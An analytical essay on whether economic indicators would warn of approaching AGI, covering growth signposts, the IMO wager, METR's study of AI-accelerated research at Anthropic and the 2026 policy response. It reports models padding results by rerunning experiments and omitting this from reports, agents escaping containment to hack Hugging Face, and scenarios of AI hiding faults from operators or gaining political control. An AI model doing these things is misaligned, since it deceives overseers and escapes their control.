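Fast growth also would not show how close AGI was. In the simple task model with σ at 0.5, if AI takes over a further 2% of all tasks each year, growth reaches 10% only after AI has taken over about 57% of them. If it takes over 5% a year, growth exceeds 10% in the first year, when people still do almost all tasks.

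Growth below the 10% benchmark would be similarly ambiguous. It could mean that AI is far from AGI, or that bottleneck tasks or slow adoption are holding growth down while laboratories come close to AGI. The threshold is most useful as a test of whether AI has already transformed the economy. It is a late warning, because a government that waited for 10% growth would ignore the smaller signs that came before it.

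### The signposts compared

The lags in this table run from the economic change to the published figure. They do not include the time firms take to adopt AI.

| Signpost | Direction if AI is transforming the economy | Reading | Lag | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Well above normal | Around its historical average in July 2026 | About a month after each quarter, plus revisions | Investment booms and recoveries |
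| Productivity growth | Up, perhaps after a dip | No break from recent levels in July 2026 | Months, plus revisions | Gains that began before generative AI |
| Capital's share of income | Up, and accelerating | Rising on its old trend | Months | Housing and measurement errors |
| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Up | Rising on its old trend | Up to a year or more | The long shift towards software |
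| Electricity generation | Faster growth | Slightly faster than usual | Months | Data centre construction |
| Real interest rates | Up, especially for distant years | Up during 2026 | Seconds | Monetary policy and heavy borrowing |
| Young people's employment in exposed jobs | Down compared with other jobs | 19% behind in June 2026 | About six weeks | Education and trends from the pandemic |
| Total employment | Down, or slower growth | No widespread losses from AI by June 2026 | Weeks, plus revisions | Recessions and population change |
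| Ratings of job automation | Different jobs become automated | No change in the pattern up to 2019 | Years | Other automation and shifting standards |

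## Capability gains in narrow fields and inside laboratories

All these signposts cover a whole economy or a large part of one, so AI could improve enormously in a single field, or inside a single company, without affecting any of them.

The worry about companies centres on AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI. It has four steps:

1. AI becomes good at AI research.
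2. The laboratory that built it uses it to develop the next model.
3. The next model is better at research too, so the one after that arrives sooner.
4. The laboratory sells little of this ability in the meantime, so the rest of the economy barely changes until very late.

The sums involved are tiny compared with the world economy. If the leading laboratories employ 10,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, the total is $10 billion a year, under 0.01% of world output. If AI made every one of them ten times as productive, hiring people to do the extra work would cost another $90 billion a year, still less than 0.1% of world output.

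Official figures might not include the gains AI brings to a company's internal research. Nobody buys the research a company does for its own use, so statisticians generally value it at what it costs. If AI doubles the number of discoveries a laboratory makes on the same budget, the laboratory's measured output stays the same.

The fourth step is the least secure. A laboratory that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue it needs to buy computers. But chips can't serve customers and run experiments at the same time, so a laboratory that cares enough about speed may prefer to use its chips for research. In 2026 the leading laboratories were selling AI on a huge scale and also using it to build their next models. The economic-warning argument is seriously weakened only if their internal AI becomes far more capable than what they sell.

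### The Olympiad wager

Mathematics was an early test of how far AI could advance in one field while the economy continued as usual. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for near-term forecasts on which they disagreed and found very few. Yudkowsky summarized the results by saying that Christiano's view implied huge GDP increases and his own implied quick progress on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days. About one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal.

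Christiano at first put the chance of AI reaching that standard by 2024 at around 1%, then revised his numbers after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, his record of the wager, his final probability that an AI would win gold in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 is 8%, and Yudkowsky's is 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, and set out a rule for deciding which problem was hardest.

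A gold medal would therefore multiply the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's judgement by

0.16 / 0.08 = 2,

while four years without one would multiply the odds in favour of Christiano's by 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano originally suggested that people who trusted the two men equally should afterwards give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter thought this far too strong, since neither man had spent long on the question, and proposed a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote.

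Shortly before the July 2025 contest, Epoch AI noted that no AI system had achieved a gold-medal score. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so that month, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won. Each system solved five of the six problems but failed on the sixth, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule, so his more confident forecast held up.

Christiano had written in advance that if he lost, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second change multiplies the odds by 7/3, so he must have thought an early gold medal was more than twice as likely if the world was heading for a hard takeoff than if it was not. He reasoned that an early medal would suggest that social facts and engineering effort, rather than slow, smooth scaling, would limit takeoff.

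He also said that a gold medal would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. It would be equally little evidence about investment in economically important areas, because theorem proving isn't one. He had already said in the 2021 discussion that a gold medal "could be well before massive economic impact", and that only its coming so soon would surprise him. Losing the wager therefore counted more against his record of forecasting AI's abilities than against his forecast of economic growth.

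### Mathematics without growth

AI has since solved problems far harder than those in school contests. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed on his blog. The conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s.

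AI had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but American output was still growing at roughly its historical average.

This is to be expected, since few people do mathematics for a living and hardly anyone buys proofs. Even the prize for solving a Millennium problem is about what one of the AI researchers in the example above costs to employ for a year.

Mathematics is also unusually easy for AI to practise. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, so a system can attempt huge numbers of problems and get reliable feedback on each one. No program can check as reliably whether a sales pitch will work or whether a hospital has organised its wards well. Success at proving theorems is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will be able to do most other jobs.

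The results rule out a simple version of the economic-warning argument, in which AI cannot become extraordinary at anything important without first transforming output. They leave open a more careful version, because it concerns the broad abilities that AGI would need. That version depends on whether AI research is more like mathematics or more like running a hospital. AI research resembles mathematics in that the field is small and researchers can often score a new training method on a benchmark. But a serious experiment can occupy thousands of chips for days, and a good researcher has to judge which experiments are worth running.

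### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about progress inside a laboratory comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study by a small METR team, between August and October 2026, of whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The team examined the performance of released and unreleased models, training computation, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

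One analysis concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measure of this progress is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

According to Lorica, the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other laboratories. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On the central estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help, and AI adds the other 0.8. If the true speed-up is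 1.4 and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it adds only about a third of the old pace.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions and disclose how far its findings depended on the redacted material. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

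*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's own threshold for this kind of acceleration. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution must be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had done so. It gave as its reasons the models it expected to build and how fast it was advancing overall, not the observed performance of its existing models.

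A day earlier, in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card's statement is about a single model, while the other is about where the company expects its research to go.

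The threshold was evidently hard to judge even with the data available. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold by that date, nearly four months before Anthropic's announcement.

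### What a doubled pace requires

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, argues that AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress in effective compute comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. Let c be the growth rate of training computation and m the growth rate from algorithms. If c doesn't change and the total rate doubles, algorithms have to improve k times as fast as before, where

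c + k·m = 2(c + m), which gives k = 2 + c/m.

The value of k is 2.5 if computation was growing half as fast as algorithms were improving, and 3 if the two rates were equal. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Better algorithms in turn need both researchers and chips for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental compute).

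With the same chips, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so they need more and more help to keep up the pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten, which she compares to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her figure. This agreement is limited support for her estimate. METR gave little weight to a similar staff survey in its May review, partly because its earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

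Kwa (2026), of METR, estimated how much coding agents had raised researchers' output, using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so the gain in research must be smaller. Kwa found that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

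Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The Census Bureau's figures on AI adoption imply that only half of American firms will be using AI by the end of 2028. On her timetable, superintelligence would arrive before most firms had started using AI.

### Models that customers cannot use

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the acceleration is hard to see in Anthropic's public models alone. Those models are consistent with a single jump in capability, with the model called Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier company document. Someone who tested every public model on the day of its release could have missed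 the change, so GDP statistics were unlikely to show it.

Faster progress also makes delays in release matter more. If a laboratory releases each model six months after finishing it, its customers are six months of progress behind the laboratory. If the pace of progress doubles, the same delay leaves them behind by what used to be a year of progress.

Government restrictions and company pauses can lengthen the delay before new models reach the economy. Lawfare reported that the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Such a pause widens the gap between the models the company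 has and those the economy can use. Amodei also said that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which slightly slows the internal research loop.

None of this is as secret as the project Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. Anthropic announced its pause, and outsiders know that better models exist, though they don't know how much better those models are.

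### How well AI does research on its own

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of whether AI can replace a researcher, which is much harder than helping one. Epoch asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method that improves on a strong baseline, then compared the results with a human method from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI learns from its own previous mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours on a graphics chip and no internet access.

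On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying techniques it already had access to. But its method made training much slower, and at similar running times it achieved 15% of the gain. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and Fable 5 stated that the only point of its extra runs was to "fish for better checkpoints". Its final report barely acknowledged this, and Sol's omitted it altogether. A laboratory that relies on such systems needs people to check their work, which reduces the time it saves.

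Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, did better but still did not fully solve the task, so carrying out a known idea was evidently difficult too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on more ordinary tasks drawn from its own work. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

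These results are compatible with METR's, because a researcher with good ideas can work much faster when an AI writes and runs the code, even if the AI's own ideas are poor. The results weigh against an early version of the loop that runs without people. But they come from one invention task and one organisation's work, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those from a year earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

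### Broad automation or a software explosion

These results followed an existing dispute over whether research could run far ahead of the economy. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the economy, not from research. Research accounts for a small part of economic activity, and much past growth had other sources, such as more machinery per worker. They also argued that a researcher's job involves a lot besides abstract reasoning, so AI that could do the whole job would also be able to do most other jobs. On this view, the public would already see AI taking over ordinary work by the time it could run a laboratory.

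Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the opposite case the same year for Forethought, a research organisation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mechanism as AI improving the software that AI runs on, which produces more capable AI, which finds further improvements. A laboratory can run many copies of an automated researcher day and night on the chips it already has, without first building a factory or persuading a hospital to change its procedures.

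The outcome depends on how quickly ideas run out. Suppose that every doubling of all the research done so far improves software by a factor of 2^r, and that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that twice-as-good software does research twice as fast. Each doubling of software quality then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about a third longer than the last, and progress fades. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each takes about 71% as long as the last, and the whole infinite series fits into less than three and a half times the length of the first. With a first doubling of three months, that would be about ten months. Something would stop the process before it became infinite, but it could go a long way first.

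The main objection is that a shortage of computing power could dampen the acceleration, a view for which Chan and colleagues cite Erdil and Barnett, among others. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that research depends only on the quality of the AI doing it. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, as Cotra assumed, software that is twice as good speeds up research by a factor of only √2, and progress accelerates without new chips only if r is above 2, rather than above 1. Automated researchers might get around part of this by designing experiments that need less compute.

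If laboratories do need more chips, outsiders can see the purchases. Anthropic's huge computing commitments are already public, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion that needs purchases on this scale would leave plenty of evidence in order books and power contracts, much more than one that runs on existing chips.

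METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks. The doubled pace is more telling because it came while most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Research at one leading laboratory sped up well before broad automation, which counts against the idea that the two must advance together. It doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett on full automation, which Epoch AI's test suggests is still some way off. If the last parts of a researcher's job turn out to need general abilities, AI that has them could also do much other work, and the economic signs would depend on how quickly firms adopted it.

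### Measuring research automation directly

Another approach is to watch the laboratories instead of the economy. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how much AI research has been automated and what effects this has. Several resemble economic indicators, but for a single company, and they have similar weaknesses.

| Measure | Change if AI is taking over research | What else could cause it |
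|---|---|---|
| Number of AI researchers | Falls | Budget cuts, or researchers leaving to start companies |
| Uses of computing power | More goes to running AI inside the company | Staff using AI for sales or administration |
| Computing's share of research spending | Rises | Larger training runs, or dearer chips |
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding and more checking | A change in the kind of research |
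| Actions AI may take without approval | The list grows | Carelessness, or pressure to save time |
| Computation needed for a given test score | Falls faster | A lucky human discovery |

For example, a laboratory that spends $10 billion on staff and $40 billion on computing has a computing share of 80%. If it keeps the same staff and raises its computing budget to $90 billion, the share becomes 90%. The increase could mean machines are doing more of the research, or just that the next model is very large. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. A rising computing share would be stronger evidence of automation if researchers were also writing less code and more of the chips were running AI for internal use.

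Outsiders can already estimate some of these numbers. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent groups start with the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power, since public sources contain some evidence of both. It is easier to find out how many chips a company buys than how it divides them between customers and research. If it moved a third of its chips from serving customers to research, its orders would look the same, although its revenue might fall short of expectations.

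The rest has to come from the companies, which have good commercial reasons to keep it private. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. They consider four measures promising: how companies divide their computing power, computing's share of research spending, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI tried to subvert the research process. Officials could then learn of an acceleration before it appeared in GDP. However, industry totals can understate an acceleration at a single company. If one laboratory doubled its pace and four others did not change, the average would rise by only 20%. METR's estimate for Anthropic shrank in the same way when it included other companies' models.

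## Whether the signs would come, and be understood, in time

Faster research inside a laboratory is most worrying if it can lead to disaster before it leads to economic growth. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that it can. He thought people should care about when the point of no return comes, which could be years before the world economy speeds up.

### Two effects of one cause

Kokotajlo's argument has four steps:

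1. AI is the only technology likely to make the world economy grow much faster within about twenty years. He considered space mining, fusion power and 3D printing, and doubted that any of them would do it. Growth will therefore speed up some time after AI gains the necessary abilities.
2. The point of no return would also come some time after AI gains certain abilities.
3. The abilities that speed up growth may differ from the ones that cause a catastrophe, and the delays may differ too.
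4. Either event could therefore come first, and anyone who expects them to come together has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match.

Let C₁ be the date at which AI could first speed up growth, and L₁ the delay before growth responds. Let C₂ and L₂ be the corresponding date and delay for the point of no return. Growth speeds up first only if

C₁ + L₁ < C₂ + L₂.

Suppose AI that could transform the economy appears in 2030 and takes six years to spread, while a more dangerous AI appears in 2033 and does irreversible harm within a year. The harm then comes in 2034, two years before economic growth speeds up, even though the useful AI appeared three years before the dangerous one.

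Kokotajlo accepted that growth could come years before the point of no return, but thought the point of no return would more likely come first.

He had several reasons to expect AI to become dangerous before it sped up the whole economy. Companies would first have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms that have already paid for their equipment. Political or military control can change hands faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. An AI with harmful aims might not even have to take control. It might only have to persuade powerful people to keep ignoring the few who were worried, as many respected people would already be advising. Rival governments might also keep their best AI to themselves, or AI propaganda could damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer deal with the problem.

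Cost could also separate the two events. Kokotajlo imagined a very clever AI that costs $1 million a day to run and becomes the power behind a political faction. That is $365 million a year, which a large faction might be able to raise. The same AI could not profitably replace a worker who costs $50,000 a year until its price had fallen 7,300-fold, which would take almost four years if the price fell tenfold every year. The example works only if cheaper and weaker systems have not already transformed the economy, and Christiano expects that they will have.

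Kokotajlo also thought his opponents faced a dilemma. If all the important abilities arrive together, takeoff is abrupt and there is little growth beforehand. If they arrive separately, the dangerous ones could be among the first. This shows that growth might not come first, but not how likely that is. Companies work hard to make AI profitable and try to stop it from doing harm, so C₁ probably comes before C₂. His argument about delays is stronger, because firms have been slow to use AI for much of their work, while a cyberattack can succeed without its victims changing how they work.

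### The European conquests

Kokotajlo cited the European empires as a precedent. He argued that Europeans used a technological advantage to conquer much of the world, mostly before world output accelerated. By 1700 they directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution began in about 1760, and world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo thought that by 1700 it was already too late for anyone else to do much about European dominance.

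Christiano once compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo replied that in a sped-up version of that history, upheavals as large as the conquests would come before growth noticeably rose.

Christiano thought growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. He used population figures, which go back further than reliable figures for output.

| Period | Annual population growth, Britain | Annual population growth, Spain |
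|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% |

Growth of 0.14% a year was very fast for the time. At that rate, the world's population would have multiplied more than 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000. Rough estimates put the real increase at about fiftyfold.

Kokotajlo answered with estimates of world output that show several earlier spurts of growth, such as 0.23% a year in the ninth century and 0.47% a year between 1300 and 1350. Someone living through the growth before 1700 could have taken it for another spurt or for recovery from a disaster. Christiano replied that growth at such rates over many centuries, through both disasters and recoveries, was new.

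Kokotajlo then put the history into modern terms. In his scenario, American output doubles in 15 years (4.7% growth a year) and again in the next seven (10.4% a year), and an observer concludes only at the end that the economy has entered a new era. Christiano said this would not surprise him and that perhaps he and Kokotajlo did not really disagree. Kokotajlo suggested that respectable economists could keep attributing the acceleration to catch-up growth and chance until about the fifth year of the second doubling. He also conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his case less than he had thought.

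By the end of this exchange, the disagreement was more about whether people would understand the growth than about whether it would come before AGI. An observer who waited until the fifth year of the second doubling would have ignored two decades of unusual growth.

The analogy has other weaknesses. World output is a poor measure of what was happening in Europe, and Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better one. Epidemics and conquest killed much of the population of the Americas, which lowered the world total while Europe was growing. Britain took most of India after 1757, and European states divided up most of Africa after 1880, so much of the conquest happened during or after the acceleration. The conquerors were also states pursuing their own aims, and Kokotajlo asked what in this history would correspond to an AI that its makers fail to control. He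 warned against relying on the comparison. The history does show that a modest advantage in ships, weapons and organisation can decide who holds power while world production hardly changes.

### Reasons to keep abilities hidden

Even profitable abilities might never reach the market. In his published transcript with Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that a partial ability can be worth more hidden than displayed. An AI may wait until it can hide all its plans. Its owners may also wait if their technology is not yet good enough for their main purpose and demonstrating it would attract unwelcome attention.

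A simple comparison shows when hiding pays. Suppose a company could earn b by selling an ability now, but selling it would create a probability q of losing a later prize worth V, because rivals would copy it or a government would step in. The company does better to hide the ability if

q·V > b.

With sales of $20 billion and a prize of $1 trillion, hiding pays if the chance of losing the prize is above 2%.

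A warning sign can also look like good news. Yudkowsky imagines an early AI that understands its situation just well enough to avoid some of the behaviour its operators would object to. The operators see fewer problems and conclude that the AI is well behaved. But fewer visible faults could mean either that training has worked or that the AI has learned what people notice, and the operators cannot tell which from the number of faults alone.

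In 2026 the leading AI companies still needed revenue to pay for their chips. A government project with its own budget, or a company so far ahead that it no longer needed customers, would have a stronger incentive to hide its progress.

### How much a boom should change anyone's mind

Even if visible economic change comes first, people would still have to judge how much it should change their minds, because a boom would be consistent with either an ordinary technology or approaching AGI.

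Imagine someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near and an 80% chance that AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries can use, such as electricity. They think a boom is 90% likely if AGI is near and 60% likely if it isn't. After seeing a boom, they should put the probability that AGI is near at

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

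The boom was 90% likely if AGI was near and 60% likely otherwise, so it raises the probability that AGI is near only from 20% to 27%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 1.5 here. Someone who thought ordinary technologies cause such booms only 30% of the time would have a ratio of 3 and should move from 20% to 43%.

Several signs of the same boom are weaker evidence together than they seem. If high investment, rising share prices and growing revenue were independent, and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would raise a probability of 20% to 46%. They are not independent, because optimistic investors push up share prices, which helps companies pay for data centres, and AI companies sell some of their services to one another's customers and suppliers. The probability should therefore be much closer to 27%, the figure for one sign alone.

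Growth of 15% in a large, rich country at peace would be far more informative, and few people could dismiss it as another dot-com boom. Suppose there is a 30% chance of seeing such growth before AGI if AGI is near, but only a 1% chance if AI is an ordinary technology. The likelihood ratio is 30, so seeing it would raise the probability that AGI is near from 20% to 88%.

But such a sign would come late. In the two-part economy where AI's output triples every year, growth first exceeds 15% in the fifth year, and the first one-year doubling of output begins about 17 months after that year ends. Slower growth in the meantime also wouldn't be much reassurance. On the same assumptions, even if AGI is near, there is a 70% chance that 15% growth won't be seen before it arrives, so the absence of such growth should lower the probability that AGI is near only from 20% to 15%.

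Whether seven percentage points matter depends on how sure people need to be before they act. The boom changes policy only for governments that would start preparing for AGI at a probability between 20% and 27%. A government with a threshold of 10% would already have been preparing, and one with a threshold of 50% would still be waiting. An economic sign can therefore be real, early and correctly understood but still have almost no effect on what people do.

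### What raised the alarm in 2026

American output and productivity were growing at ordinary rates in mid-2026, yet a burst of proposals to slow down or control AI appeared that summer, prompted by a security breach.

OpenAI disclosed in July that a group of its AI agents had left the environment it set up for them and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Within days, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia then pushed to add rules on containing models to another bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

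About a week after the disclosure, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement's main reason for concern is that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI's abilities might advance faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that work. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and they cited no economic data.

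Signatories could add personal comments, and akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) contains the 70 that were public at the launch. Most of their evidence comes from inside the companies. Alex Cloud of Anthropic had been writing code a year earlier and now only gave Claude instructions. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training there, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month. Dawn Song of Meta cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real weaknesses in software, and Walker Smith, also of Meta, called the Hugging Face breach a clear warning. A few people mentioned labour markets or economic shocks, but only as risks, and none gave an economic statistic. Opinions about urgency differed, and Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

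In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Anthropic's chief executive gave similar reasons for calling for a slowdown (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He listed serious economic disruption among AI's risks but did not use it as evidence that the danger was close. He noted that the incident was easy to dismiss because it had done little economic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

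In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. By then METR had published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Amodei again based his case for acting now on capability, writing that everything was happening faster and that AI was surpassing people in one field after another.

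Members of Congress mostly cited the incidents and the warnings. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models escape from tests and hack other companies, and Don Beyer referred to recent incidents and a growing number of expert warnings. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) also emphasised expert warnings, developers losing control of their agents, and unexpectedly fast progress. He mentioned economic disruption only in passing. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups cited whistleblowers' accounts as well as the summer's incidents.

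The government's most forceful intervention that year also followed a judgement about what AI could do. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided its abilities resembled those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models.

People therefore cited almost no economic data among their reasons. This is partly because the data showed little unusual, but better data might not have changed the proposals much. Most of the proposals are about control, and growth figures can show that AI is useful but not whether it does what its developers want. The breach showed both that the agents were capable of a serious attack and that their developer had failed to contain them.

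Money may also have influenced events indirectly, since fewer politicians might have listened to AI companies without their high revenue and investment. But commercial success gives people a reason to distrust the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition for money makes the risks worse. He points out, however, that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Faster growth at an AI company strengthens the economic evidence that AI matters, but it also makes the company's warnings easier to read as advertising.

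### From alarm to action

The events of 2026 support Christiano's expectation of widespread alarm before very powerful AI appears, though not his view of what would cause it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the momentum for a slowdown to unsettling leaps in capability over the summer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. All this happened before AI had transformed economic output. In 2020, Kokotajlo had described a similar future, in which profitable products, rapid research and small failures alarmed everyone while world growth was still normal.

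Alarm was also greater inside the AI laboratories than outside them. One anonymous Anthropic employee wrote in July that many politicians and others outside the laboratories still suspected the capabilities were marketing, while people inside were debating whether AI would escape their control in two years or four. Several signatories hoped the letter itself would help. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that the industry might need to coordinate. Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that no sign short of AGI could establish common knowledge of this kind. A letter from more than a thousand insiders is a fair attempt at a fire alarm, although people outside the industry could still disbelieve it.

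Yudkowsky doubted that alarm would lead to the right actions. He complained that during the Covid pandemic, rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had mostly secured their own supplies, and that the measures he considered obvious were not even under discussion. He thought people who worry about AI enjoy imagining a big event that proves them right and suddenly gets all their favourite policies considered. He also expected small precursors to get little attention. He gave the example of an attack that killed 100 people before 11 September 2001, which he thought would not have drawn a proportionate share of the response that followed the attacks of that day.

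On these last two points, events have gone against him so far. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did little economic damage, but it led to a bill within days and to a pause in parts of OpenAI's model development. Policies that safety advocates had wanted for years came up for consideration. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills that were before Congress in early December. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

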